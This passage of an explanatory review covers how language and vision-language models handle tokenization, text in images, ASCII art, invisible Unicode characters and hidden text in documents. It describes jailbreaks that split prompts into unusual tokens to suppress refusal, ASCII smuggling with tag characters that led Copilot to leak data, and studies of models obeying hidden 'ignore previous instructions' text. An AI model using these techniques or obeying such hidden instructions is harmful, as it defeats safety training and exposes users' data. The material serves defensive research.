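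The researchers then added up to 20 random splits, one at a time, to 16 of the sentences. Surprise rose with the number of splits in all 16, but at very different rates. In nine sentences, each new split tended to raise surprise more than the one before, and in four it tended to raise it less. The number of splits is therefore a poor guide to how much surprise will rise in a particular sentence.

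### A weakened refusal signal

Wolf and colleagues next examined the version of OLMo-2-7B trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained two probes on normally tokenized prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. The first separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second sorted harmful requests into six topics. The table shows the probes' accuracy on 63 harmful requests left out of their training data.

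| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the adversarial one | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial, chosen to prevent refusal | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random cuts weakened both the refusal signal and the topic signal. Adversarial cuts weakened the refusal signal much further, but weakened the topic signal no more than random cuts did. The model could retain much of what a request was about while losing the signal that it should refuse.

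The researchers then restored the signal for 80 requests that had drawn unsafe answers. While the model was answering, they added the average difference between its internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. The model refused 78.7% of the requests, and only 5% still drew unsafe answers. When they added a random direction of the same strength instead, 92.5% still drew unsafe answers. The model's refusal mechanism was therefore intact, but the unusual tokens failed to activate it. Adding the signal also made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts, so it is not a practical defence.

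### Training the model to respond consistently

An obvious remedy is to train models on many tokenizations, and Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about how to do this. The first concerns the text that the model learns to predict. If its tokenization varies at random, the model has to predict the cuts as well as the words, which adds unavoidable error. If the seven possible cuts of "paper" in the earlier example were equally likely, the extra error would be ln 7, or about 1.95 nats, each time the word appears. A model trained this way also learns to produce non-canonical tokens itself. In three models trained with heavy retokenization, 42% to 92% of the output tokens were non-canonical.

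According to the second proposition, varying only the prompt's tokenization adds no such error. Every tokenization of a prompt carries the same information about the right answer, so an ideal model would do equally well with all of them. Training a real model this way could still reduce its performance.

The researchers therefore varied only the prompts, in a method they call consistency training. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt with its normal tokens, and the model in training receives the same prompt split into different tokens. Training penalizes differences between the two models' predictions or, in some versions, their internal states. The method needs no examples of correct answers, because the model learns to reproduce its own normal behaviour. The researchers used 1,547 harmful and 4,053 harmless prompts, including some repeats, and the new tokenizations averaged 3.6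 times the length of the normal ones.

The next table shows results for the version that compares predictions. Attack success is the share of 200 new, adversarially tokenized harmful requests that drew answers another AI model judged unsafe. The other columns give percentage-point changes on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Model | Attack success before and after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
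|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| gemma-3-4b | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The protection is large on all three models, but a drop of more than 20 points in instruction following would be hard to accept in a product. The share of safe requests wrongly refused hardly changed on OLMo, from 6.5% to 6.8%, but rose from 6% to 19% on Llama. A version that matched internal states at the end of the prompt and throughout the answer reduced accuracy less on the two smaller models.

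Some of the absolute figures are probably too high. When a person checked 56 answers that the judging model had labeled unsafe, only 39 complied with the harmful request. A second judging model gave lower rates throughout, but it also scored the trained models as much safer than the original.

The protection didn't reliably extend to other attacks. After training on predictions, OLMo and gemma became more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the prompt. One version of the training reduced the success of both attacks on all three models, but it lowered gemma's mathematics score by 54 points.

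When the researchers left harmful prompts out of the training, attack success on OLMo fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. Yet this training removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's internal states for harmful requests with normal and unusual tokens. The refusal probe's accuracy under attack rose only from 31.7% to 33.3%, compared with 92.1% when the training included harmful prompts. Making the model process different tokenizations more alike was therefore not enough to restore refusal.

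### Would a model that reads bytes have the same problem?

These experiments show that changing the tokenization is enough to weaken refusal. Tokenization may not be the only cause, and a model without a tokenizer could still be unsafe.

A model that reads one byte at a time can receive a given text in only one way. The seven ways to split "paper" become a single sequence of five bytes, so retokenization is impossible. But mismatched generalization isn't defined in terms of tokens, so it can still occur. A misspelling, a Cyrillic а or a request in a rare language changes the bytes, and the model may understand the new input even if its refusal training covers it poorly.

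The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, then tokenized the text normally. The share of unsafe answers from the original OLMo model rose from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training with harmful prompts, the share was at most 1%, even though the training had included no deliberate misspellings. This fits the finding that models treat unusual token splits as misspellings, and suggests that both weaken refusal in a similar way.

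The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a misspelling changes the tokens as well as the letters. A byte model might do better, since replacing one letter of "paper" changes only one of its five bytes, while a tokenizer may produce several new tokens. But it might not if its refusal training contained only correctly spelled requests. To find out, researchers would have to give a byte model and a token model the same training and compare how often they refuse misspelled requests that both understand. None of these studies made that comparison. The results from training without harmful prompts suggest that a byte model, too, would need practice in refusing unusual text.

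## Can models read words in pictures and letter drawings as people do?

Vision-language models read clean text in a picture almost as well as typed text. But they fail to read some pictures that people read easily, and they sometimes replace an unlikely word with a more likely one. They also have trouble with drawings made of typed characters, whose meaning depends on how the rows line up.

### From patches to words

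A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, as Lee, Ak and colleagues explain in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026). The encoder turns patches of the image into vectors. The connector converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for tokens. The language model processes these vectors along with the user's request and writes its answer one token at a time.

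Each new token depends on both the image and the text so far. An ideal reader would combine the two like this:

P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context).

The first factor on the right measures how well the word fits the strokes on the page. The second, the language prior, measures how likely the word is in that place. Suppose a page contains the misspelling "prbolem", and the strokes fit it 50 times better than they fit "problem". If "problem" is 10,000 times more likely in that sentence, it is still the more probable reading by a factor of 200. A model doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but its training on ordinary text also biases it toward the more likely word.

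People, too, read partly by predicting likely words, which is one reason they overlook typing errors. Traditional OCR programs do this much less and recognize characters mainly from their shapes.

Models rely most on their expectations about likely words when the image is poor. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions given as typed text and as pictures of text. With large type or standard fonts, models did almost as well on the pictures as on typed text, and sometimes slightly better. They did worse on pictures when the text was hard to make out, and then tended to fill in likely words. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that current models also struggle with text in video that is very small or blurred by motion. Training on such images helped Tang and Shin's model beat much larger ones on text of 20 pixels or less.

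### Words that people can read and models can't

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for text that, unlike blurred text, is hard only for models. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in two and joined halves of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and printed the two halves of each word on top of each other, the first in red and the second in green.

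Ten people, all native readers of the script they were tested on, identified every item. Of the nine models tested on the idioms, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, getting 5.2% exactly right. The best score on the English words was 20%, which GPT-5 reached after a hint that the picture held an eight-letter word in two fused halves. Some words were much easier for the models than others. They recognized "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none, while the human readers reported no meaningful difference in difficulty.

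Ten readers are enough to show that the items are legible, but too few to measure how often people in general would fail. The English prompts may also have lowered the models' scores. They required answers without explanation or thinking, and the hint described the halves as "diagonally fused", although the researchers had overlaid them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found an even sharper contrast. The researchers made 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. Ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, transcribed the images at two sizes. The table shows how often they got a text exactly right.

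| Text and image size in pixels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined, 512 × 512 | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Shaded, 512 × 512 | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Outlined, 64 × 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded, 64 × 64 | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

The models failed to read the shaded text in the large images even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find the second. Many then produced a second text unrelated to the real one. But the models read the shaded text almost perfectly once the image was small enough for the outlines to vanish. So they can recognize the shaded letters, and sharp edges seem to interfere. A system that can resize an image and process it again might avoid the failure, but the researchers didn't test this. They also used only one style of image, and mostly the smaller, faster models from each company.

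Two benchmarks from November 2026 suggest that vision is still a weak point for the newest models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives examples that GPT-6 Astra and three other models all got wrong. In one kind of failure, the model reports what such an image would usually show, and in another it fails to combine parts into a whole. The examples don't show how common these failures are. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), whose questions are easy for people, errors in visual perception accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models. Neither benchmark repeats the tests with cut idioms or two-layer images, so they don't show whether the newest models can read those.

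### Models that correct what they copy

A model that can't read a picture may produce nonsense, which a user might notice, but a plausible correction is harder to spot. Lee and colleagues tested for such corrections with FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters in each document. Depending on the version, they scrambled the letters inside some words, replaced letters with similar-looking ones or replaced whole words with random letters. They rendered every page clearly and had 15 systems transcribe it. Transcriptions were scored against the altered text, so correcting a word counted as an error.

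The table shows results for five of the systems on English pages with scrambled words. Tesseract is a traditional OCR program, and olmOCR-2-7B is a vision-language model trained specifically to transcribe documents.

| System | Error rate on scrambled words | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Error rate on normal pages | Error rate on undamaged words in scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
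| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 59% | 0.42% | 3.76% |

The 59% for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors. The model copied more than 95% of the scrambled words correctly and silently corrected about 3% (59% of its 4.81% error rate). Qwen3.5-4B silently corrected less than 1%. The paper's text sometimes describes the larger percentages as shares of all altered words, which makes silent correction sound far more common than it was.

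Scrambling some words on a page can also make models misread the others. When about 7% of the words were scrambled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the rest was 7.3 times as high as on normal pages. Because unscrambled words far outnumbered scrambled ones, most of the errors on these pages were in words that nobody had altered. A model's accuracy on normal pages did not predict this effect. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B read normal text equally well, but errors on unscrambled words barely rose for Gemini-3-Flash and rose sixfold for Qwen3.5-4B.

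Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to the strength of their language priors. Gemini-3-Flash is a problem for this explanation because, as a general-purpose model, it has extensive knowledge of language, yet it copied text as faithfully as traditional OCR. Larger models in the Qwen families were also not consistently more sensitive to the alterations. A strong prior may make rewriting possible, but training must affect how much a model relies on it.

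To see when rewriting occurs, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and none of those replaced with random letters, which resemble no real word. At some layers, it gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the normal version, so the alteration affected its processing. Restoration depended on how far the scrambling had moved the model's internal state. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where that state was closest to the one for the normal word. No restored word had more than seven letters, probably because scrambling changes a long word more.

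Telling the model to copy typos exactly cut the extra errors on scrambled pages by about half, from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points. But it also raised the error rate on normal pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses the image of a page into a small number of vision tokens, the vectors that its language model receives in place of text. Its developers reported that 64 to 400 of these could be enough for a page. The researchers used 112 pages of English, then removed any help from language by replacing all the text with random strings of two to ten letters. The table shows transcription accuracy on both kinds of page for DeepSeek-OCR, in three modes that use increasing numbers of vision tokens, and for three other systems.

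| System | English text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny mode | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small mode | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base mode | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

The paper emphasizes the fall from 88% to 20%, but that applies only to the mode with the fewest vision tokens. The pattern across modes fits the formula above, in which the model depends more on guessing likely words when it keeps less visual detail. When the researchers changed only a few words, DeepSeek-OCR correctly guessed "already" from "ayreadl" but wrongly guessed "expected" from "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated".

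PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that finds and recognizes text in separate steps, lost only 4.9 points, so the random letters were legible. But the other traditional system in the comparison gave no useful results. It treated the whole page as a single block and so scored below 10% even on normal text.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Altering characters raised the error rates of five vision-language models by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for two traditional systems. Reordering words made little difference.

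The researchers also compared some models' predictions with and without the image, to find out whether the models produced plausible but wrong words because they ignored the image. For olmOCR-2-7B in Greek, the image contributed less to these errors than to confusions between similar letters, while for Qwen3-VL-8B it contributed more. Plausible wrong words can therefore also come from misreading the image, and a model's expectations about language don't explain all of them.

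Vision-language models sometimes read text more accurately than traditional OCR. On normal Korean pages in FaithC4, Tesseract got 40% of the words wrong, while most of the models got fewer than 10% wrong.

### Words drawn with characters

In the examples so far, the letters themselves carry the meaning. In a letter drawing, often called ASCII art after an early standard for encoding characters, the meaning lies in the arrangement:

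```
#   #
#   #
#####
#   #
#   #
```

A person sees a capital H, because the eye groups marks that are close together or in line. The file stores a single string of 29 characters, four of which are line breaks. Each row takes up six places, including its line break, so if rows, columns and places are all counted from zero, a mark's place in the string is

6 × row + column.

The marks that form the left side of the H touch on the screen, but they are six places apart in the file, at positions 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24.

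Tokens make even this spacing irregular. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for a single #, one for three spaces, one for five #s and one for a line break. The left side of the H is then in tokens 0, 4, 8, 10 and 14, and the right side is in tokens 2, 6, 8, 12 and 16. Both sides are in token 8 in the middle row. To recover the shape, a model needs the number of characters in each token and has to keep a running count along every row.

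*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) points out that image patches can have coordinates for height and width, while a model has to infer the rows of a text from its line breaks. Columns in ordinary documents are also hard to follow because, according to *SubTokenTest* (2026), tokenizers often merge several spaces or join a table's dividing lines to the neighbouring words. In the word-search puzzles of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), removing the spaces between letters made accuracy fall faster as the grids grew. The tokenizer cut the unspaced rows into small chunks that often didn't match the words, even those spelled from left to right.

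If tokens are the main obstacle, models should do better when they receive the same drawing as an image. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,135 drawings of things such as birds and aircraft. The models chose from four descriptions, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Drawing as text | Drawing as image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
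| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.8% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |

Images helped two of these models a lot and GPT-4o only slightly. Adding the text to the image gave no real benefit. The models are now old, and a limit of 50 output tokens left little room for reasoning. The drawings came from a public website, so some may have been in the training data.

*Perceptual Gaps* tested models on drawings of random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits, and showing the drawings as images barely helped models read them exactly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read none of the text versions exactly and only 0.16% of the images, though the average similarity between its answers and the correct strings rose from 39% to 55%. Exact scoring is strict for long strings. A model that read each character correctly 70% of the time would get a whole 11-character string right only about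 2% of the time (0.7¹¹). Models also can't use their knowledge of language to guess the characters in a random string. The paper didn't measure how well people read the drawings, so its claim that people find them easy rests on informal evidence.

Training may explain why images don't solve the problem. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found that open vision-language models face a trade-off between recognizing fine text and seeing the shape that the characters form together. A model that is good at reading small print may pick out the individual # signs but miss the H they form. Models failed in a similar way on the two-layer images, where sharp detail hid a larger pattern.

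Models do better with simple diagrams. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used text grids that show the relative positions of up to eight objects. GPT-4.1 described the grids with 72.5% accuracy but scored only 53.6% when drawing them from a description. All six models they compared were better at reading the grids than drawing them, perhaps because a model can read one relation at a time but has to satisfy all of them at once when it draws.

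The difference affected reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of questions about the objects correctly from a description alone, 92.8% when it also had a correct grid, and 83.8% when it first drew its own grid. Training on 4,000 examples raised Qwen3-30B's drawing score from 29.2% to 67.9% and its accuracy on questions without a grid from 75.0% to 82.2%. Models can therefore learn layout from a stream of tokens, though the format makes it harder.

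Luo and colleagues cite work in which researchers used letter drawings to get past refusal training.

### Filters that transcribe an image first

Many filters accept only text. To use one on images, a developer can transcribe them with another program and run the filter on the transcript. The filter then checks only that program's reading of the image, which can differ from both the user's and the main model's.

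The transcript may leave out text that a person can see. With the two-layer images, a filter would receive only the outlined words, with no sign of the others. Image size is another risk, because the same model transcribed the outlined text from a large image and the shaded text from a small one. If the transcriber and the main model shrink an image by different amounts, they may read different words from it. High accuracy on ordinary documents is little reassurance, because an attacker chooses which images to send.

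Layout can be lost even when every character is right. A perfect transcript of the H above contains only #s, spaces and line breaks, so a filter that searches for words will find none, although a person looking at the picture would still see the letter.

Silently correcting misspellings when transcribing an image can help or harm. Suppose a spam filter blocks the word "lottery" and an image contains "lotetry". If the transcript keeps the misspelling, a simple word list misses it. If the model corrects the spelling, the filter catches the word, so a less accurate transcript can be more useful for filtering. But correction can also add words that were never in the image, which could lead the filter to block something harmless or leave a human reviewer with a false record.

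A single model that both reads an image and judges it doesn't need a separate transcript, but it still makes errors. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as moderators of Chinese posts in which some characters had an altered appearance. People could identify 99% of the altered characters even without context. On the altered posts, the models kept only 75.7% of the correct decisions they had made on the originals. They missed more harmful posts and blocked more harmless ones. Giving them images instead of text helped with some kinds of alteration and hurt with others.

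The researchers also had each model write down the characters it read, the message it took them to mean and its verdict. Some answers got the characters wrong and some got the message wrong, but the most common failure was a wrong verdict after an adequate reading. Better transcription would not fix those errors, and neither would converting text to an image and reading it again, which some developers use as a defence.

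## Which characters can a model read that a person cannot see?

Unicode contains more than a hundred characters that are normally invisible. A model can receive any of them, because a tokenizer works from stored bytes. Whether the model understands them depends on its training, what the surrounding product removes first, and whether it can run code to decode them.

### What invisible characters are for

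The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of its standard, describes what each kind of invisible character does.

Joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. Arabic script is cursive, so software normally joins the letters of a word. Persian uses the same script, but some Persian words contain letters that should stay apart. In the Persian for "I want", the prefix *mi-* does not connect to the verb, although no space separates them. Writers type a zero-width non-joiner between the two to keep them apart. The opposite character, the zero-width joiner, signals that letters should connect.

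In Indic scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses, the same two characters affect how a cluster of consonants looks. The joiner is an instruction to draw the first consonant in a shortened "half-form". The non-joiner usually keeps the full consonant and adds a mark showing that no vowel follows. The joiner also combines emoji. A woman, a joiner and a rocket appear as one picture of an astronaut, but without the joiner they appear as a woman beside a rocket.

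The zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which have no visible spaces between words.

Direction marks are for text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with a left-to-right script. Software works out the direction from the letters, but punctuation has no direction of its own. If a Hebrew sentence ends with "C++", the plus signs follow the direction of the Hebrew, and the screen shows "++C". An invisible left-to-right mark after the plus signs restores the correct order. For longer passages, writers can set the direction with one control character and end it with another.

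A variation selector follows another character and specifies which version of it to display. After a heart symbol, one selector specifies a plain black heart and another a coloured emoji. Others specify the form of a Chinese character or a Mongolian letter. Selectors work only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed, and anywhere else they change nothing on the screen.

Tag characters, which spelled out "Language Log" between the empty brackets, were created to label the language of a text. They mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of ASCII, an early standard for encoding characters. The Unicode Consortium has since deprecated their use as language labels, and they now appear mainly in emoji for regional flags, such as Scotland's. According to the Unicode standard, they can express "only tag values and never textual content itself", but a model trained on text that contains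 them may have learned to treat them as letters.

### Why software hides them

Programs support different parts of Unicode, so a program may receive text containing a joiner it can't handle. Unicode classes joiners and similar characters as "default ignorable" because drawing an empty box in their place would break up the word. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that programs give unsupported joiners, direction marks, zero-width spaces and variation selectors no visible shape and no width.

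Web developers once complained that software did not hide invisible characters well enough. In *Default ignorable code points*, an issue filed with the web standards body W3C, Ishida (2011) asked that browsers never show direction controls as empty boxes. He noted that these boxes often appeared in page titles and pop-up messages.

The Consortium makes an exception for annotation characters, which separate a short note from the text it explains. If a program hid these markers, the note would run into the main text and could change its meaning. Programs that don't support the markers should therefore show something in their place.

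Whether a character is invisible can also depend on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 displayed nothing and left the layout unchanged, though the paper warns that some may be visible in other browsers or editors. The test did not cover variation selectors, which belong to a different category, so the total number of invisible characters is higher.

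Some programs also have a mode that reveals hidden characters.

### When the screen shows a different order

Direction controls are invisible, but they can change what a person reads. Suppose a file stores the word "houseboat". Direction controls can make "house" and "boat" two separate blocks within a right-to-left passage. The screen then puts the first block on the right, so a person reads "boathouse" while a program that processes the stored characters receives "houseboat".

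*Trojan Source*, a paper by Boucher and Anderson that became public in 2021, showed that the same effect can disguise computer code. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, processes characters in their stored order, but programmers reviewing the code see the displayed order. Most programming languages reject stray control characters among the instructions but allow them in comments, which are notes for human readers, and in quoted text. The controls can affect the display beyond the end of a comment, so a comment can look like code and code can look like a comment.

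In one example, a short Python program appears to take 50 from a bank account that holds 100. When the program runs, the balance stays at 100, because a command that looks like part of a comment stops the withdrawal before any money is taken. The code the reviewer sees differs from the code the computer runs, but both are valid Python.

Boucher and Anderson produced examples in twelve languages, including C, Java and SQL. Shared software depends on people reviewing one another's contributions, but even a careful reviewer would see nothing wrong on the screen. Most browsers and editors preserve the control characters when someone copies and pastes text, so a programmer could pick them up from a code sample on a website. The researchers got the same results outside Unicode, with a Chinese and an Israeli encoding standard, since any standard for mixed-direction text needs some way to control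 the order.

The *Trojan Source* researchers gave software makers 99 days' notice before publishing. According to their announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, many compilers, code editors and code-sharing sites added defences during that time.

In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson ask programming languages to forbid direction controls that remain open at the end of a comment or quoted text. A complete ban would cause trouble for programmers who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic, but ordinary mixed-direction writing normally closes each control. Boucher and Anderson also ask editors and code-sharing sites to mark the controls with a visible symbol or a warning.

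This problem also affects AI coding agents, which write and run commands for a user. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that a person who approves an agent's command may see a different command from the one that runs. A language model that checks the stored text receives the characters in the same order as the compiler, but a model working from a screenshot receives them in the order the person sees.

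### Hidden instructions to chatbots

In January 2024, the prompt researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow instructions written in tag characters. A user pasted in what looked like simple text, and the chatbot created an image that was not requested in the visible text. Within days, Rehberger published a tool for making and decoding hidden text of this kind and named the technique ASCII smuggling. He suggested that models could interpret tag characters because their training data contained some.

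According to Ars Technica, as quoted by Language Log, a chatbot can also add invisible characters to its own answer, so private information could leave a system inside text that looks harmless. Rehberger used such characters in an attack that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's emails and files. News reports in August 2024 said that Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

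In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tested several popular assistants. Android Authority reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot had protections. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes the difference to input sanitization, which cleans the text before the model processes it.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, Google declined to act and classed the problem as social engineering, meaning an attack that works by deceiving people. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, lists false identities and data breaches among the risks, especially in Google's office software.

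Google's classification is hard to defend because users can learn to recognize a suspicious email, but however careful they are, they can't see characters that the screen doesn't display. An assistant that processes emails or web pages by itself may also read the hidden text before any person has looked at the email or page.

FireTail (2026) reports that a second test, with text hidden in emoji, worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek's result doesn't show that the company had fixed the earlier problem, because the two tests used different characters. The results table gives only a tick or a cross for each assistant, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

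Tag characters have since spread beyond chatbots: Microsoft (2026) found them in phishing emails, where they served to get words past filters.

### Do models follow invisible instructions unaided?

*Reverse CAPTCHA*, which Graves published in February 2026, measured this over many trials. He took 30 trivia questions and inserted an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. An answer counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Three things varied:

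- the invisible characters, which were either tag characters or zero-width characters
- access to a tool for running Python code, which every model had in some trials and not in others
- the amount of help in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model

At the lowest level of help, the system prompt did not mention hidden text. At the second, it mentioned that certain invisible characters were present and contained an instruction. At the third, it also explained how to decode them. The fourth kept this explanation but changed the hidden instruction to a typical attack, telling the model to ignore all its previous instructions.

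Five models gave 8,308 answers, including those to control questions with no hidden text. The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over both kinds of character and all four levels of help.

| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
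| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A code tool helps so much because decoding is a simple calculation on code points. A model decoding token by token often fails, but a few lines of Python do it perfectly. The models that complied typically wrote such a program.

These averages do not measure how often a model would obey an invisible instruction in an ordinary document, because at three of the four levels of help, the developer's instructions told the model to expect a hidden message. With no hint and no tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool but no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%.

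The averages can be separated with a little algebra. Let *x* be Sonnet's compliance without a hint and *y* its average compliance with one. If the four levels had equal numbers of trials, then with the code tool

(*x* + 3*y*) / 4 = 71.2%.

Since *x* was between 0 and 11%, *y* must have been between about 91% and 95%. Sonnet could nearly always decode the text when given a hint, but rarely did so without one. The high figures therefore measure its ability to decode the text, while the unhinted figures measure how often it follows text it hasn't been told about.

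The unhinted figures apply to an attacker who controls only a web page or an email. Such an attacker could add visible decoding instructions, but a person might notice them. Graves points out that the hinted figures matter when an attacker can also influence the model's prompt, for example through the description of a tool that an agent uses. Even an unhinted success rate of a few per cent could be enough for someone who sends thousands of emails to assistants that can run code.

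Models from different companies differed in which characters they could decode. With the code tool and a hint, Opus followed the harmless instructions in tag characters every time, but those in zero-width characters only 48% to 68% of the time. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers or training data differ. OpenAI could also have removed tag characters before they reached the model, which would produce the same result and fit the reports about ChatGPT. Opus decoded tag characters, so Anthropic evidently did not remove them from the developer interface that Graves used, and any cleaning in the Claude app must have happened elsewhere.

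Across trials with and without the tool, switching from harmless wording to the typical attack wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. The comparison is uneven because the attack wording always came with full decoding rules, while the averages for the harmless wording seem to include trials with no hint. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less despite having more help, which suggests that their training had taught them to distrust such wording. Sonnet's increase may come from the extra help alone.

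The automatic grading was also imperfect. It marked only 62% to 90% of answers to control questions as correct. Graves attributes the lower scores with tools to long answers that the grading program failed to match, so some of the compliance rates may also be wrong.

All five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots had resisted FireTail's tests, so the low unhinted rates may not hold for Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, which had been susceptible. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since then. Newer models can still act on text that a person can't see, although the two later tests that showed this did not use invisible characters. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* found that in July 2026 one of twelve assistants obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page and three warned the user. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard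 (2026) found that Claude and OpenAI's Codex both solved a quiz problem that was in a PDF's text layer but not on its visible page.

### Making misplaced characters visible

Unicode experts have begun to reconsider when software should hide these characters. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) responds to outside proposals to store invisible data in variation selectors. It calls a character "misplaced" if it has no reasonable meaning in its context, and recommends that software display such characters as a missing glyph, often an empty box. Prompt injection is one of the reasons it gives.

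Under these criteria, a tag character is misplaced unless it belongs to a valid emoji. The twelve tag characters between Language Log's brackets would therefore become visible. A string of variation selectors after a single emoji would also become visible, because only the first selector can have any effect. Joiners in Persian words and variation selectors after heart symbols would remain hidden.

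The criteria would not expose every hidden character. A single zero-width space inside "paper" meets none of them, so the word would still look normal. Direction controls don't meet them either, unless the same one occurs twice in a row. A missing glyph alerts only people, because the model would receive the same characters as before.

The Unicode Consortium has taken up at least part of the proposal. Its *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the review notes for a version planned for 15 September 2026, describes revised rules for variation sequences and related changes to the standard's section on security. Its draft summary of the release, *Unicode® 18.0.0* (2026), also lists new requirements for variation selectors. Users would see no difference until browsers, editors and chat programs adopted the new rules.

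## What happens when a document's visible page and its stored text differ?

When a document's visible page and its stored text differ, a person reads the page, while an AI system may read the page, the text or both. The hidden text can consist of ordinary letters that the page doesn't show, or shows as something else, so it doesn't need invisible Unicode characters.

### How the page and the text come apart

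A PDF file specifies which glyphs to draw, which fonts to take them from, and where to put them on the page. To search the document, copy a passage or read it aloud, software also needs the character that each glyph represents, which PDFs often store in a separate table. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the format is older than language models and that its standard doesn't require the drawn page and the stored text to match.

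The simplest cases are white text on a white page and text too small to notice. Extraction usually discards colour and size, so the hidden words come out looking like the rest of the text. A font can also draw one character as another. If it draws d as "c", o as "a" and g as "t", the stored word "dog" appears on the page as "cat". Nothing looks faint or out of place, so even a careful reader has no reason to be suspicious.

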